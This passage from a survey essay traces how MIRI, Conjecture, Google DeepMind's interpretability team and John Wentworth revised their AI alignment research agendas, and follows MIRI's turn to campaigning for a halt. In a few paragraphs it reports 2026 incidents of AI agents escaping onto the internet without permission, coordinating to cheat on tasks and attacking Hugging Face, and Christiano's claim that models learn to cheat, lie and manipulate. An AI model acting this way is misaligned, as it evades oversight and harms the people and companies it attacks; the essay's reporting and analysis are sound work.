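SAEs do beat simpler methods in a few results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions one study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though they did worse than simpler methods when the text was only in English. Researchers also keep changing the basic SAE method. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, trains SAEs on longer chunks of text instead of single words or parts of words.

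The largest recent gains come from mathematics. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) uses SAE units to match items in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, with their counterparts in three other such languages. The SAE units beat the model's ordinary activations on all three, by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30, and beat direct text comparison by about 0.15 to 0.17. On seven programming languages, they did slightly better than ordinary activations on some and worse on others. Direct text comparison beat them on all seven, possibly because programming languages share many keywords. The proof results are the kind of win the DeepMind team had looked for in 2025, although the task is much further from safety than detecting harmful requests.

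## MIRI: from technical research to policy

Redwood and Google DeepMind replaced one kind of technical work with another, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made technical research a lower priority. In December 2020 it announced that its main research programme had largely failed. During 2023 it changed its priorities again, putting policy first, public communication second and research third, because it no longer expected technical work to be ready in time.

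MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on making such AI safe.

### The mathematics of agents

MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it calls agent foundations, in 2014. Standard models of reinforcement learning, including the one Turner used for his theorems, place the agent outside its environment. The agent observes the world and acts on it, but its own machinery is not part of that world. MIRI wanted mathematics for agents that are part of the world they reason about, a subject it calls embedded agency.

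MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, lists four things that make such agents hard to describe: they have no sharp boundary with their surroundings, they are smaller than the world they have to understand, they must reason about themselves, and their parts may work against each other. A chess program has none of these problems, because it can represent the whole board and no move can damage the program. But an AI that managed the building that houses its computers couldn't store a complete model of the building, because that would have to include a complete model of its own memory. It could also switch itself off by cutting the power to save money.

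Logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore doesn't let a reasoner give a 10% chance to the claim that some uncalculated digit of pi is a 7, since the definition of pi already determines the digit. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement proves true. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably quick strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for claims that a distant digit is a 7, although only one in ten of them came true. A trader who sold every such share would gain an average of ten cents per share indefinitely. The algorithm rules this out, so its prices must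 settle near ten cents, a probability of 10%. ARC later took up a similar problem with its heuristic estimators.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Soares did not present it as engineering. He called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He recalled being confused at ten about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been confused about it too. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought that people's ideas about "aiming" a powerful AI at a task were still confused in this way.

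Soares worried about this mainly because of a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who pursue ice cream and video games and use birth control. He feared that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, would likewise produce powerful systems whose goals differed from the ones their developers trained for. Turner's 2022 essay on reward also distinguishes what training rewards from the goals a system ends up with, though Turner drew much less alarming conclusions.

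### The private research of 2017

MIRI (2017) announced in its fundraising appeal that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent that was about as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and ran software experiments on some specific alignment problems. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

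Soares argued for starting afresh because he thought systems like those of 2018 would stay too opaque to align, even if researchers greatly improved their measured robustness. He did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning, or to handle tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon. The advantage for MIRI was that good engineers could contribute to the new research, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

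Outsiders know little more than this about the work because MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private unless somebody specifically decided to release them. One reason was that understanding alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would do so. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible rounding error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, or probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning.

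He also reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in private, where they didn't first have to consider whether an idea might be dangerous. He thought explaining unfinished ideas took more time than it was worth. He pointed out that most physicists could skip Michael Faraday's long laboratory notes on electromagnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism. It did not mention that if the work failed, outsiders would be unable to learn from the failure. MIRI was optimistic at the time, and Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

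### The failure announced in 2020

In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, but it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected.

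Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the theory behind it might be wrong. Anyone who wanted to try again would need to know which, because a different team might succeed if MIRI had just made mistakes, but would waste years if the theory was wrong. Some at MIRI, including Soares, still had hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the project. Others left or moved to different experiments.

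He was more definite about the pace. He argued that the field was working to a deadline, so a project that moves too slowly should give way to one with a real chance of affecting the first very powerful AI systems. MIRI had seen the slow progress in its own work, but considered it too slow only because of its forecast of how soon such systems would arrive. It might have continued if it had expected to have fifty years.

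The limited public record supports this account. MIRI had admitted disappointment a year before it stopped, so it did not invent the reason afterwards. A shortage of money can't explain the decision, because MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and chose not to hold a fundraiser that winter. The pandemic may have affected the timing. Many of the researchers had moved to the countryside in small groups, where they reported quicker feedback and more changes of direction. MIRI counted leaving the 2017 research as the biggest of these changes.

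But nobody outside MIRI can judge whether the decision was right. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI had a model of which early achievements would indicate progress, but he didn't say what they were, so readers cannot tell whether the project fell just short or never came close. Redwood published its measurements when its injury classifier proved disappointing, so readers could argue about them, whereas MIRI's readers had only its leaders' word. The admission is credible, since those leaders had spent years on the project and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

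MIRI kept working on agent foundations. In the same update, it named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the year's most interesting public work. Cartesian frames is a framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals in the field.

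### The argument for working on a halt

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a plan it thought could work. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement enforced by governments.

The article drew far more interest than MIRI had expected. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI had shifted its strategy. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better and could keep it out of reckless hands. Communications came second, mainly as a means to that end, and research third. The reasoning, including one step that the announcement mostly took for granted, runs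 roughly like this:

1. AI systems smarter than humans could arrive within years.
2. If developers build them before anyone knows how to align them, they will very probably cause human extinction.
3. Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time.
4. Governments might now agree to a halt, which would give that research more time.
5. MIRI can do more good by working for a halt than by continuing mainly with research.

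MIRI therefore ought to put most of its effort into the halt.

The claim about speed rests partly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Bourgon wrote that these models had impressed some people at MIRI more than expected, and had made it seem more plausible that a dangerous system would need few new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person forecasting 52. In a later introduction to its views, MIRI wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

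MIRI's claim that such systems would kill everyone is a judgement, and its view that alignment will not be solved in time is mostly one too. The failure of MIRI's own project was some evidence for the second view, but only about an unusual approach that hardly anyone else was trying. MIRI argued that most other researchers either worked on something other than the central difficulty or assumed it away. Christiano, who knew the same research, thought it fairly likely that improvised methods would keep working until early AI systems had changed the whole situation.

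More recent testimony favours MIRI on this point. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger is well placed to know, but he was a researcher at MIRI in 2020, so his opinion isn't fully independent of MIRI's.

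MIRI also had evidence of a political opening. Harlan Stewart, who had just taken over its newsletter, reported that Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking them for their probability of a doomsday scenario. These events were good evidence that politicians and the public would listen, but in 2023 there was hardly any evidence about whether they would stop a profitable industry.

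The argument can hold even if a halt is unlikely. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI's research would raise the chance of survival by one in ten thousand and its campaigning by one in a thousand. Campaigning would then be ten times as valuable, even though it would almost certainly fail. Critics who argue that a halt is improbable therefore also need to show that MIRI could do more good in some other way.

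The new political opening best explains why the change came in 2023. MIRI had been pessimistic about alignment for years without turning to governments. In 2018 it had explicitly declined to do outreach, because it thought most people worried about advanced AI were already doing that and its own strength lay in research. Bourgon wrote that the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had placed more hope in technical solutions despite the lack of progress. The political opening removed some of MIRI's doubt about such an agreement. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), which he prepared for the Senate forum a few weeks before announcing the shift, still describes MIRI as a research non-profit that studies the technical challenges of making AI safe.

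### New staff, a new team and a bestseller

Bourgon had been MIRI's chief operating officer. When he became chief executive, Soares became president. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to run communications, and began recruiting writers.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down". It wanted to persuade the major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and believed that nothing less would prevent disaster. In the announcement, Bourgon had suggested that governments not ready for a moratorium could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

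A new technical governance team works on the details that such policies would need. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and planned to grow to between five and eight people within the year. One of its first tasks was to find weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise specific safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability. It also planned to advise policymakers and respond to consultations from American, European and United Nations bodies. In 2026 MIRI publicised a second workshop on this kind of research at the ICML conference in Seoul.

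The researchers who had worked on agent foundations fared less well after the change. Several left MIRI. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024), some of them set up a network, AFFINE, and applied for a joint grant, but got relatively little money. The commenter strongly agreed that the subject needed an institutional home and said it still had none, so researchers were mostly applying for funding individually. The network has survived, since thezvi's *AI #192* lists an AFFINE seminar in autumn 2026.

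MIRI's greatest public success was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Its claim is slightly narrower than its title. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book as warning about any artificial superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". In principle, then, the warning might not cover a system built on the kind of new foundation that MIRI had looked for in 2017.

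The book was an immediate bestseller, and *The New Yorker* named it one of the year's best books. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions praise for the book from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and says that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

Donors were slower to respond. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year having spent about $7.1 million, similar to recent years, with $10 million left. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, just over half of its $6 million target. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported two further large gifts, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

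In late 2026, MIRI is pursuing the same strategy with more urgency. The post "Meeting the moment" starts from the premise that a global conversation about AI has begun. In another post, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, Aaron Scher addresses people in policy who have only recently learned of the danger. MIRI has also compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. In November it launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor sites in New York.

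The advertisement shows how hard it is to explain the argument to strangers. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that it never defines superintelligence, and calls it a threat to everything people love without explaining why. Viewers who already agree that extinction is bad would not learn what connects it with AI. A commenter thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

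### Did language models make no difference?

A common objection to MIRI is that it seems to stay pessimistic whatever happens. It became more pessimistic when its own research failed, and again when other people's language models turned out to be very capable. Yet those models learned a great deal from ordinary text about what people mean and value, and they mostly do what users ask. This might have reassured someone who had feared a machine that would follow every instruction literally, with disastrous results.

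Soares's comparison with evolution suggests MIRI's answer. People understand that sex can lead to children, yet they use contraceptives. An AI could likewise understand what its developers want without wanting it too. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that understanding is enough, but it also means that good behaviour by today's models is hardly evidence against MIRI's view. MIRI named no result in its 2020 or 2024 announcement that would have made it more hopeful about alignment. In 2023, only the public's reaction made MIRI a little more hopeful.

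Bad behaviour by AI systems can still count as evidence for MIRI's view, and 2026 had many examples. In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of OpenAI's agents that got onto the internet without permission, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and hacked other companies. In a November lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes only taught them to cheat more cleverly. He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

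This moved the debate partway toward MIRI's position. Christiano thought one of these incidents, in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, had unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. MIRI's prediction of extinction depends on future systems having something like both that view of humans and that ambition.

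Another critic objected to how MIRI moves from saying that AI is dangerous to saying that disaster is nearly certain. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, relied heavily on AI going very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the critic said, and did not explain why some people are more optimistic. The critic thought the likelihood of a takeover would be much more complicated to judge if researchers first had three years to work with nearly human systems. The critic would have objected less to the more modest conclusion that AI poses very large risks and survival is uncertain. That conclusion might still justify a halt, but it would make alignment research look less hopeless than MIRI thinks.

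### Were MIRI's staff suited to politics?

Even people who welcomed the new strategy wondered who would carry it out. One commenter on Bourgon's announcement pointed out that MIRI had probably recruited people for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and that policy and outreach need different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would put people off technical research.

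A dissenter inside MIRI made a similar point in a footnote to the announcement. This person accepted a short campaign for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. They wanted more of that research to support regulators directly, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. They also thought technical arguments for government advisers and company leaders were scarcer and more useful than philosophical arguments for the public.

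MIRI responded mainly by hiring people for communications and governance. It left direct lobbying largely to partner organisations, since US law limits how much a charity can do. Bourgon also said that MIRI had never meant to tie itself to one method, and should drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. The technical governance team does some of what the dissenter asked for. The book is good evidence that MIRI can reach the public, which critics of the plan had doubted most. Its influence on governments is harder to measure. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), a reader was still asking for concrete reasons to support MIRI over other organisations.

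### The bet on governments in 2026

Events in September 2026 tested the objection that a halt is politically impossible. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, after a summer in which AI agents escaped, Coxon's resignation post spread widely on 9 September and public attention to the risk surged. Three days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

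Few people would have predicted that in 2023, and it supports MIRI's belief that opinion could change quickly. It is less clear that MIRI caused the change. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that many people had been warning about AI for years without much effect outside their circles. He credits the change to the attack on Hugging Face and to striking results in mathematics, which had made outsiders ready to pay attention. He also notes that the view that reached the public, that there is a moderate probability of mass extinction, was one of the most extreme. MIRI had done as much as anyone to keep that view in circulation.

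However, the companies were not asking for what MIRI wants. Amodei proposed giving independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems and asked competitors to do the same. Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower route to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban would reduce it. His claim about a slower route is too strong if the extra time lets researchers solve problems they otherwise wouldn't. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to make it possible to stop later, when stopping would matter most.

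President Donald Trump refused even the milder request. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes his reply to a reporter who asked about a slowdown: "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. His vice-president, JD Vance, called the companies' plea for regulation a Trojan horse. Vance also told them, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti counts this as a sign of support for a ban, but Vance was telling companies to stop voluntarily and did not offer to force them.

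MIRI's position gained support outside the White House. Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and commit the United Kingdom to seeking an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with a similar aim. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban.

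The US elections that month helped too, though probably not enough. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats, who won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a halt, it would need as many as 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A US law would also be only a start, since MIRI wants an agreement among all the major powers.

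Weaker measures have better prospects. Wiblin thinks there may be veto-proof majorities for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for making those companies report incidents to Congress, and for so-called kill switches. A kill-switch law that only let somebody shut down a single system would fall well short of the off switch MIRI proposed as its fallback, which was a power to stop the whole field if necessary.

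## Shorter cases: Conjecture, John Wentworth and others

Conjecture, a company in London, replaced its main research agenda within a year of starting, and its chief executive later left to do political campaigning. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has kept the core of one agenda since 2021 but publicly revises it around the end of each year.

### Conjecture's first eight months

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in early 2022 with venture capital. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) said it would sell products because a for-profit company could raise money quickly. It expected AGI fairly soon, probably from existing kinds of neural network, and named three research directions.

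Conjecture's most original idea was to treat language models as simulators. A model that continues a detective story can produce a character who wants to solve the murder, but the model itself need not want anything. If so, researchers should ask which characters a model can produce and what causes it to produce them, as well as what the model's own goals are. Conjecture also planned interpretability research that would work on models with billions of parameters, and a history of alignment that would revisit ideas others had "abandoned too fast".

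In November 2022 Conjecture published *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, which is unusually self-critical. Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

Their interpretability paper addressed the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which later led others to sparse autoencoders. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Each of these units divides the possible inputs in two, and the network is a linear function inside each region that the divisions create. Two units whose boundaries cross make four regions, and a large network makes an enormous number. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides. The team found that polytopes mixed unrelated concepts less than neurons did, but it couldn't say how to use the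 finding and called its current practical value negligible.

The essay on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models didn't find it helpful. Refine, an incubator meant to produce radically different research agendas, mostly taught its five participants about the field, and Conjecture decided not to run it again.

None of these is a failed experiment in the way Redwood's classifier was, and the polytope experiment even came out as hoped. Conjecture complained that its results were of no use yet, but it wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and hardly any basic research achieves that in eight months. The retrospective also contains a good reason to continue. The interpretability team learned more in two months of quick experiments than in the previous six months of long projects.

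Conjecture gave a different reason for narrowing its research to one agenda. It still thought a larger portfolio of bets would have the best chance of success, but it could not afford one. Sam Bankman-Fried had been among its backers, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy twelve days before the retrospective appeared. In the retrospective, Conjecture mentioned only "recent events" and said funding was already tight before them. It also admitted that it had earlier spent a few months making its work easier for funders to understand, which slowed its research.

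So the November statement gives a change of circumstances as the reason for choosing a single agenda, and mentions a poor opinion of earlier results as background. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) also posted the retrospective on the AI Alignment Forum, where Ben Pace replied that he appreciated the distinction they made between shipping things they liked and making progress on alignment.

### Cognitive emulation

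The single agenda was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. In *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), Conjecture proposed building AI systems that reason in steps like a person's, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system could combine ordinary code and neural networks in any way, without copying the brain, as long as each part did what a human reasoner would do at that point and had no hidden side effects.

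Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. It accepted that a useful system would need some, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to mark where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors unless a programmer labels a piece of code "unsafe". Someone looking for the cause of such an error then knows where to start.

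The aim was modest by the standards of alignment research. A CoEm system would stay within roughly human abilities, and its developers would understand it well enough to know that it did, but it would not have good values of its own. Laws, audits and management already work tolerably well on people, whose abilities are similarly limited. Conjecture's test was that replacing the people in any arrangement with CoEm systems should not drastically change how the arrangement behaves. If an accounts department stopped passing its audits after the switch, the replacements would not be CoEm systems. Developers could use systems that passed Conjecture's test to speed up research on aligning much stronger ones.

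Conjecture justified all this by arguing that nobody can say in advance when a harmless model will turn into a dangerous one, because developers make models more capable by adding data and computing power without learning how the new abilities work. It noted that people were still discovering abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture reported no experiments, and it withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

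Conjecture also hoped that CoEm systems would be retargetable, meaning that a user could assign them almost any task, as an employer can with a person. Turner and Tadepalli had identified the same property, under the same name, as the source of power-seeking. The two views are compatible if the user chooses the target and the system never acquires goals of its own, but Conjecture did not explain how to ensure this. It expected that developers could mostly leave human emotions, values and desires out of the systems.

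### What readers objected to

Several LessWrong commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* could not tell what Conjecture was going to do. One asked for a single concrete line of research. Another wrote that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were an instruction anyone could follow, there would not be much of an alignment problem left, and that the post "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". The criticism was fair to what Conjecture had published, which stated a problem and a reason for hope but very little method. Conjecture may have had a method in private, but outsiders could not tell, as had been the case with MIRI's secret research.

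The objection about competition was more damaging. If understandable systems are always years behind, somebody else will build the dangerous kind first. Before deep learning, researchers had spent decades trying to assemble intelligence out of parts they understood, and it worked far worse than training a large network. Conjecture partly conceded this in a footnote. Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM's engineers built with a great deal of hand-crafted chess knowledge, was much weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. A commenter who would have liked the project much better seven years earlier thought it now needed "huge miracles to finish in time". The reply was that a rival group started sequencing the human genome about seven years after the first, with a different technology, and finished at about the same time.

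Others doubted that a human-like system would be safe. One pointed out that companies run by humans were already racing to build dangerous AI, so people evidently don't know how to keep human institutions safe. Another noted that a CoEm system might run much faster than a person and in many copies, and that together the copies could amount to a civilisation cleverer than ours even if no single copy was cleverer than a person. A defender answered that developers could read and edit a CoEm system's connections, wipe its memory and rerun it through the same test thousands of times, none of which anyone can do with an employee. These methods would help developers test one copy, but would be much less useful for predicting what a million copies would do together.

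Another difficulty is that networks learn some abilities, such as translating Finnish, that nobody knows how to split into small steps a person can follow. Christiano, whom Conjecture listed with Wentworth, MIRI and others as having proposed similar ideas, had already run into this problem with iterated amplification. For such tasks, a CoEm developer must either accept a large amount of Magic or do without the ability.

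### From research proposal to product

A year later, in *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that Conjecture, which had about 20 staff, was "all in on CoEm" and had its first business customers. He now described a system that splits a task into basic blocks, uses language models and ordinary software together to perform each block with perfect accuracy, and then combines the blocks. It might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would do ten simple tasks in order every time. On its web page *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture promised to use language models sparingly and train them for specific, predictable jobs.

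Perfect accuracy matters here because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. For a thousand-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts, if failures are independent. Leahy claimed that if a CoEm system could do a task once, it could do it any number of times without fault, but he gave no measurements. The claim is believable for adding up a column of figures, but much less so for deciding whether an email is a complaint, where two careful people may disagree about the answer.

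Reliability is also only part of safety, because a reliable system will carry out bad plans too. Conjecture had said from the start that CoEm would not stop malicious or negligent users.

Leahy dated the first ideas for CoEm to the late summer of 2022, a few months before the retrospective, so Conjecture was already considering a replacement when it judged its earlier work so harshly. A shortage of money can explain why it narrowed its work to one agenda, but not why it chose CoEm. Leahy's later description of the earlier work was also harsher than Conjecture's had been. In 2022 Conjecture said polytopes had been of no practical use so far but might still bring something useful closer. In 2024 Leahy listed interpretability and simulators among the things Conjecture had tried before CoEm, and summed up that period as "many months of dead ends". He cited no new result against interpretability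 or simulators.

Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument that December, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. A programmer who changes a single line has to run millions of tests and, when thousands fail, adjust settings until they pass. Leahy and Alfour thought AI was in a worse state, because Oracle's programmers can at least test each small part separately, while improving a neural network's performance on one evaluation often worsens it on another for no reason anyone can find. This is a little overstated, since methods such as causal scrubbing do test individual components. But the explanations people have tested that way have mostly scored badly, which broadly supports their argument.

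They also thought AI differed from most engineering, where things soon break if a builder goes too far beyond what he understands. AI developers, they said, can keep getting more capable systems without understanding them any better.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, as its US director. He had already advised the group and worked with it in 2023 to press governments for a pause on AGI. Since he was campaigning for a halt while calling CoEm a breakthrough, the move needn't mean that he lost faith in the technical idea. He pursued technical research and policy together for more than two years, whereas MIRI turned to policy after announcing that its research had largely failed.

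The company's end doesn't refute cognitive emulation either, because Conjecture had never published a test that the idea could fail. But it does support a complaint one reader made in 2023. The proposal had lowered his opinion of Conjecture's future value, because he thought a small organisation does most good by making things that others can use, such as Conjecture's work on interpretability and simulators. He thought cognitive emulation was disconnected from everyone else's research and would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. Another reader had liked the proposal for being that kind of bet, since hardly anyone makes them.

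### Wentworth's yearly plans

In December 2021, Wentworth published *The Plan*, in which he proposed to first sort out basic confusions about what an agent is, and then work on ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast put AGI only 10 to 15 years away. He wouldn't change strategy much unless AGI seemed to be only around 18 to 24 months away, because he thought even partial progress on the basic confusions was worth more than anything else he could do.

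His central idea is that many concepts are natural abstractions. The world contains far more detail than anyone can track, but only a small summary of it matters at a distance, and Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on roughly the same summaries. If he is right, an AI will have concepts like "tree" or "person" that match ours, and researchers might be able to find them inside it. He and his collaborator David Lorell later made this more precise with natural latents. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent of observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ if it accounts for everything they have in common,

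$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda),$$

and if it can still be worked out, at least approximately, when any one observation is missing. Take a thousand flips of a bent coin. Once you know the coin's bias, one flip tells you nothing more about another, and leaving out a flip changes your estimate of the bias by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The bias is therefore a natural latent, and two observers who saw different flips would still arrive at nearly the same one. Whether "person" works like this inside a neural network is an empirical question.

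In his 2022 update, he gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. The field did not converge, and the survey of technical safety work up to November 2025 still found about 70 agendas. By then, Google DeepMind's team had also made its best-known decoding method a lower priority. This outcome doesn't reflect badly on his judgement, since he had thought convergence less likely than not. But it did matter to his plan, because he had hoped that a field with a shared approach would move much faster.

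By the 2023 version of his plan, Wentworth had replaced ambitious value learning with a different approach. Researchers would understand agents and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that still works in new situations, look through an AI's own concepts for a suitable goal, and redirect the AI's planning towards it. This delays the choice of goal until researchers can see which concepts the AI has. It also makes the plan depend more heavily on natural abstractions, since if an AI's concepts are alien, there may be no suitable goal to find. Christiano's worry about notes that describe the world atom by atom is an example of this problem. Wentworth also explained that he works on problems that would obstruct many different plans, rather than trying to make one plan happen.

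Wentworth was more pessimistic in the 2024 update. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on an approach, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell would assume they had to do more of the work themselves. This counts as a change of circumstances because it concerns how much help they could expect, not whether the theory was right.

The same update reports that Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to change one recognisable thing in a picture without disturbing the rest. They deliberately took the quickest shortcut at every stage, hoping to learn something even if the editor failed. It did not work well, and they learned very little because any of the shortcuts could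 have caused the failure. They came to regard the project as a serious mistake, but kept the theory and went on to another project with image generators.

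## The cases side by side

The people and groups covered so far changed their agendas at least fourteen times. The table gives the main reason they stated for each change and the time between the first published objection to the old agenda and the change. These times are rough. Where nobody can date the objection, the age of the agenda is an upper limit. Some of the other times may be too short, since earlier objections could have been forgotten.

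| Who and when | Old agenda | New agenda | Main stated reason | Stopping criterion named in advance? | Time since first published objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2022 | Power-seeking theorems | Shard theory | Argument | No | At most 3 years |
| Turner, end of 2022 | Shard theory | Experiments on activations | Circumstances and personal reasons | No | Under 1 year |
| Christiano, 2021 | Iterated amplification | ELK | Argument | Partly: any plausible failure story | About 3 years |
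| Christiano and ARC, 2022 | Other approaches to ELK | Heuristic arguments | Argument | No | About 1 year |
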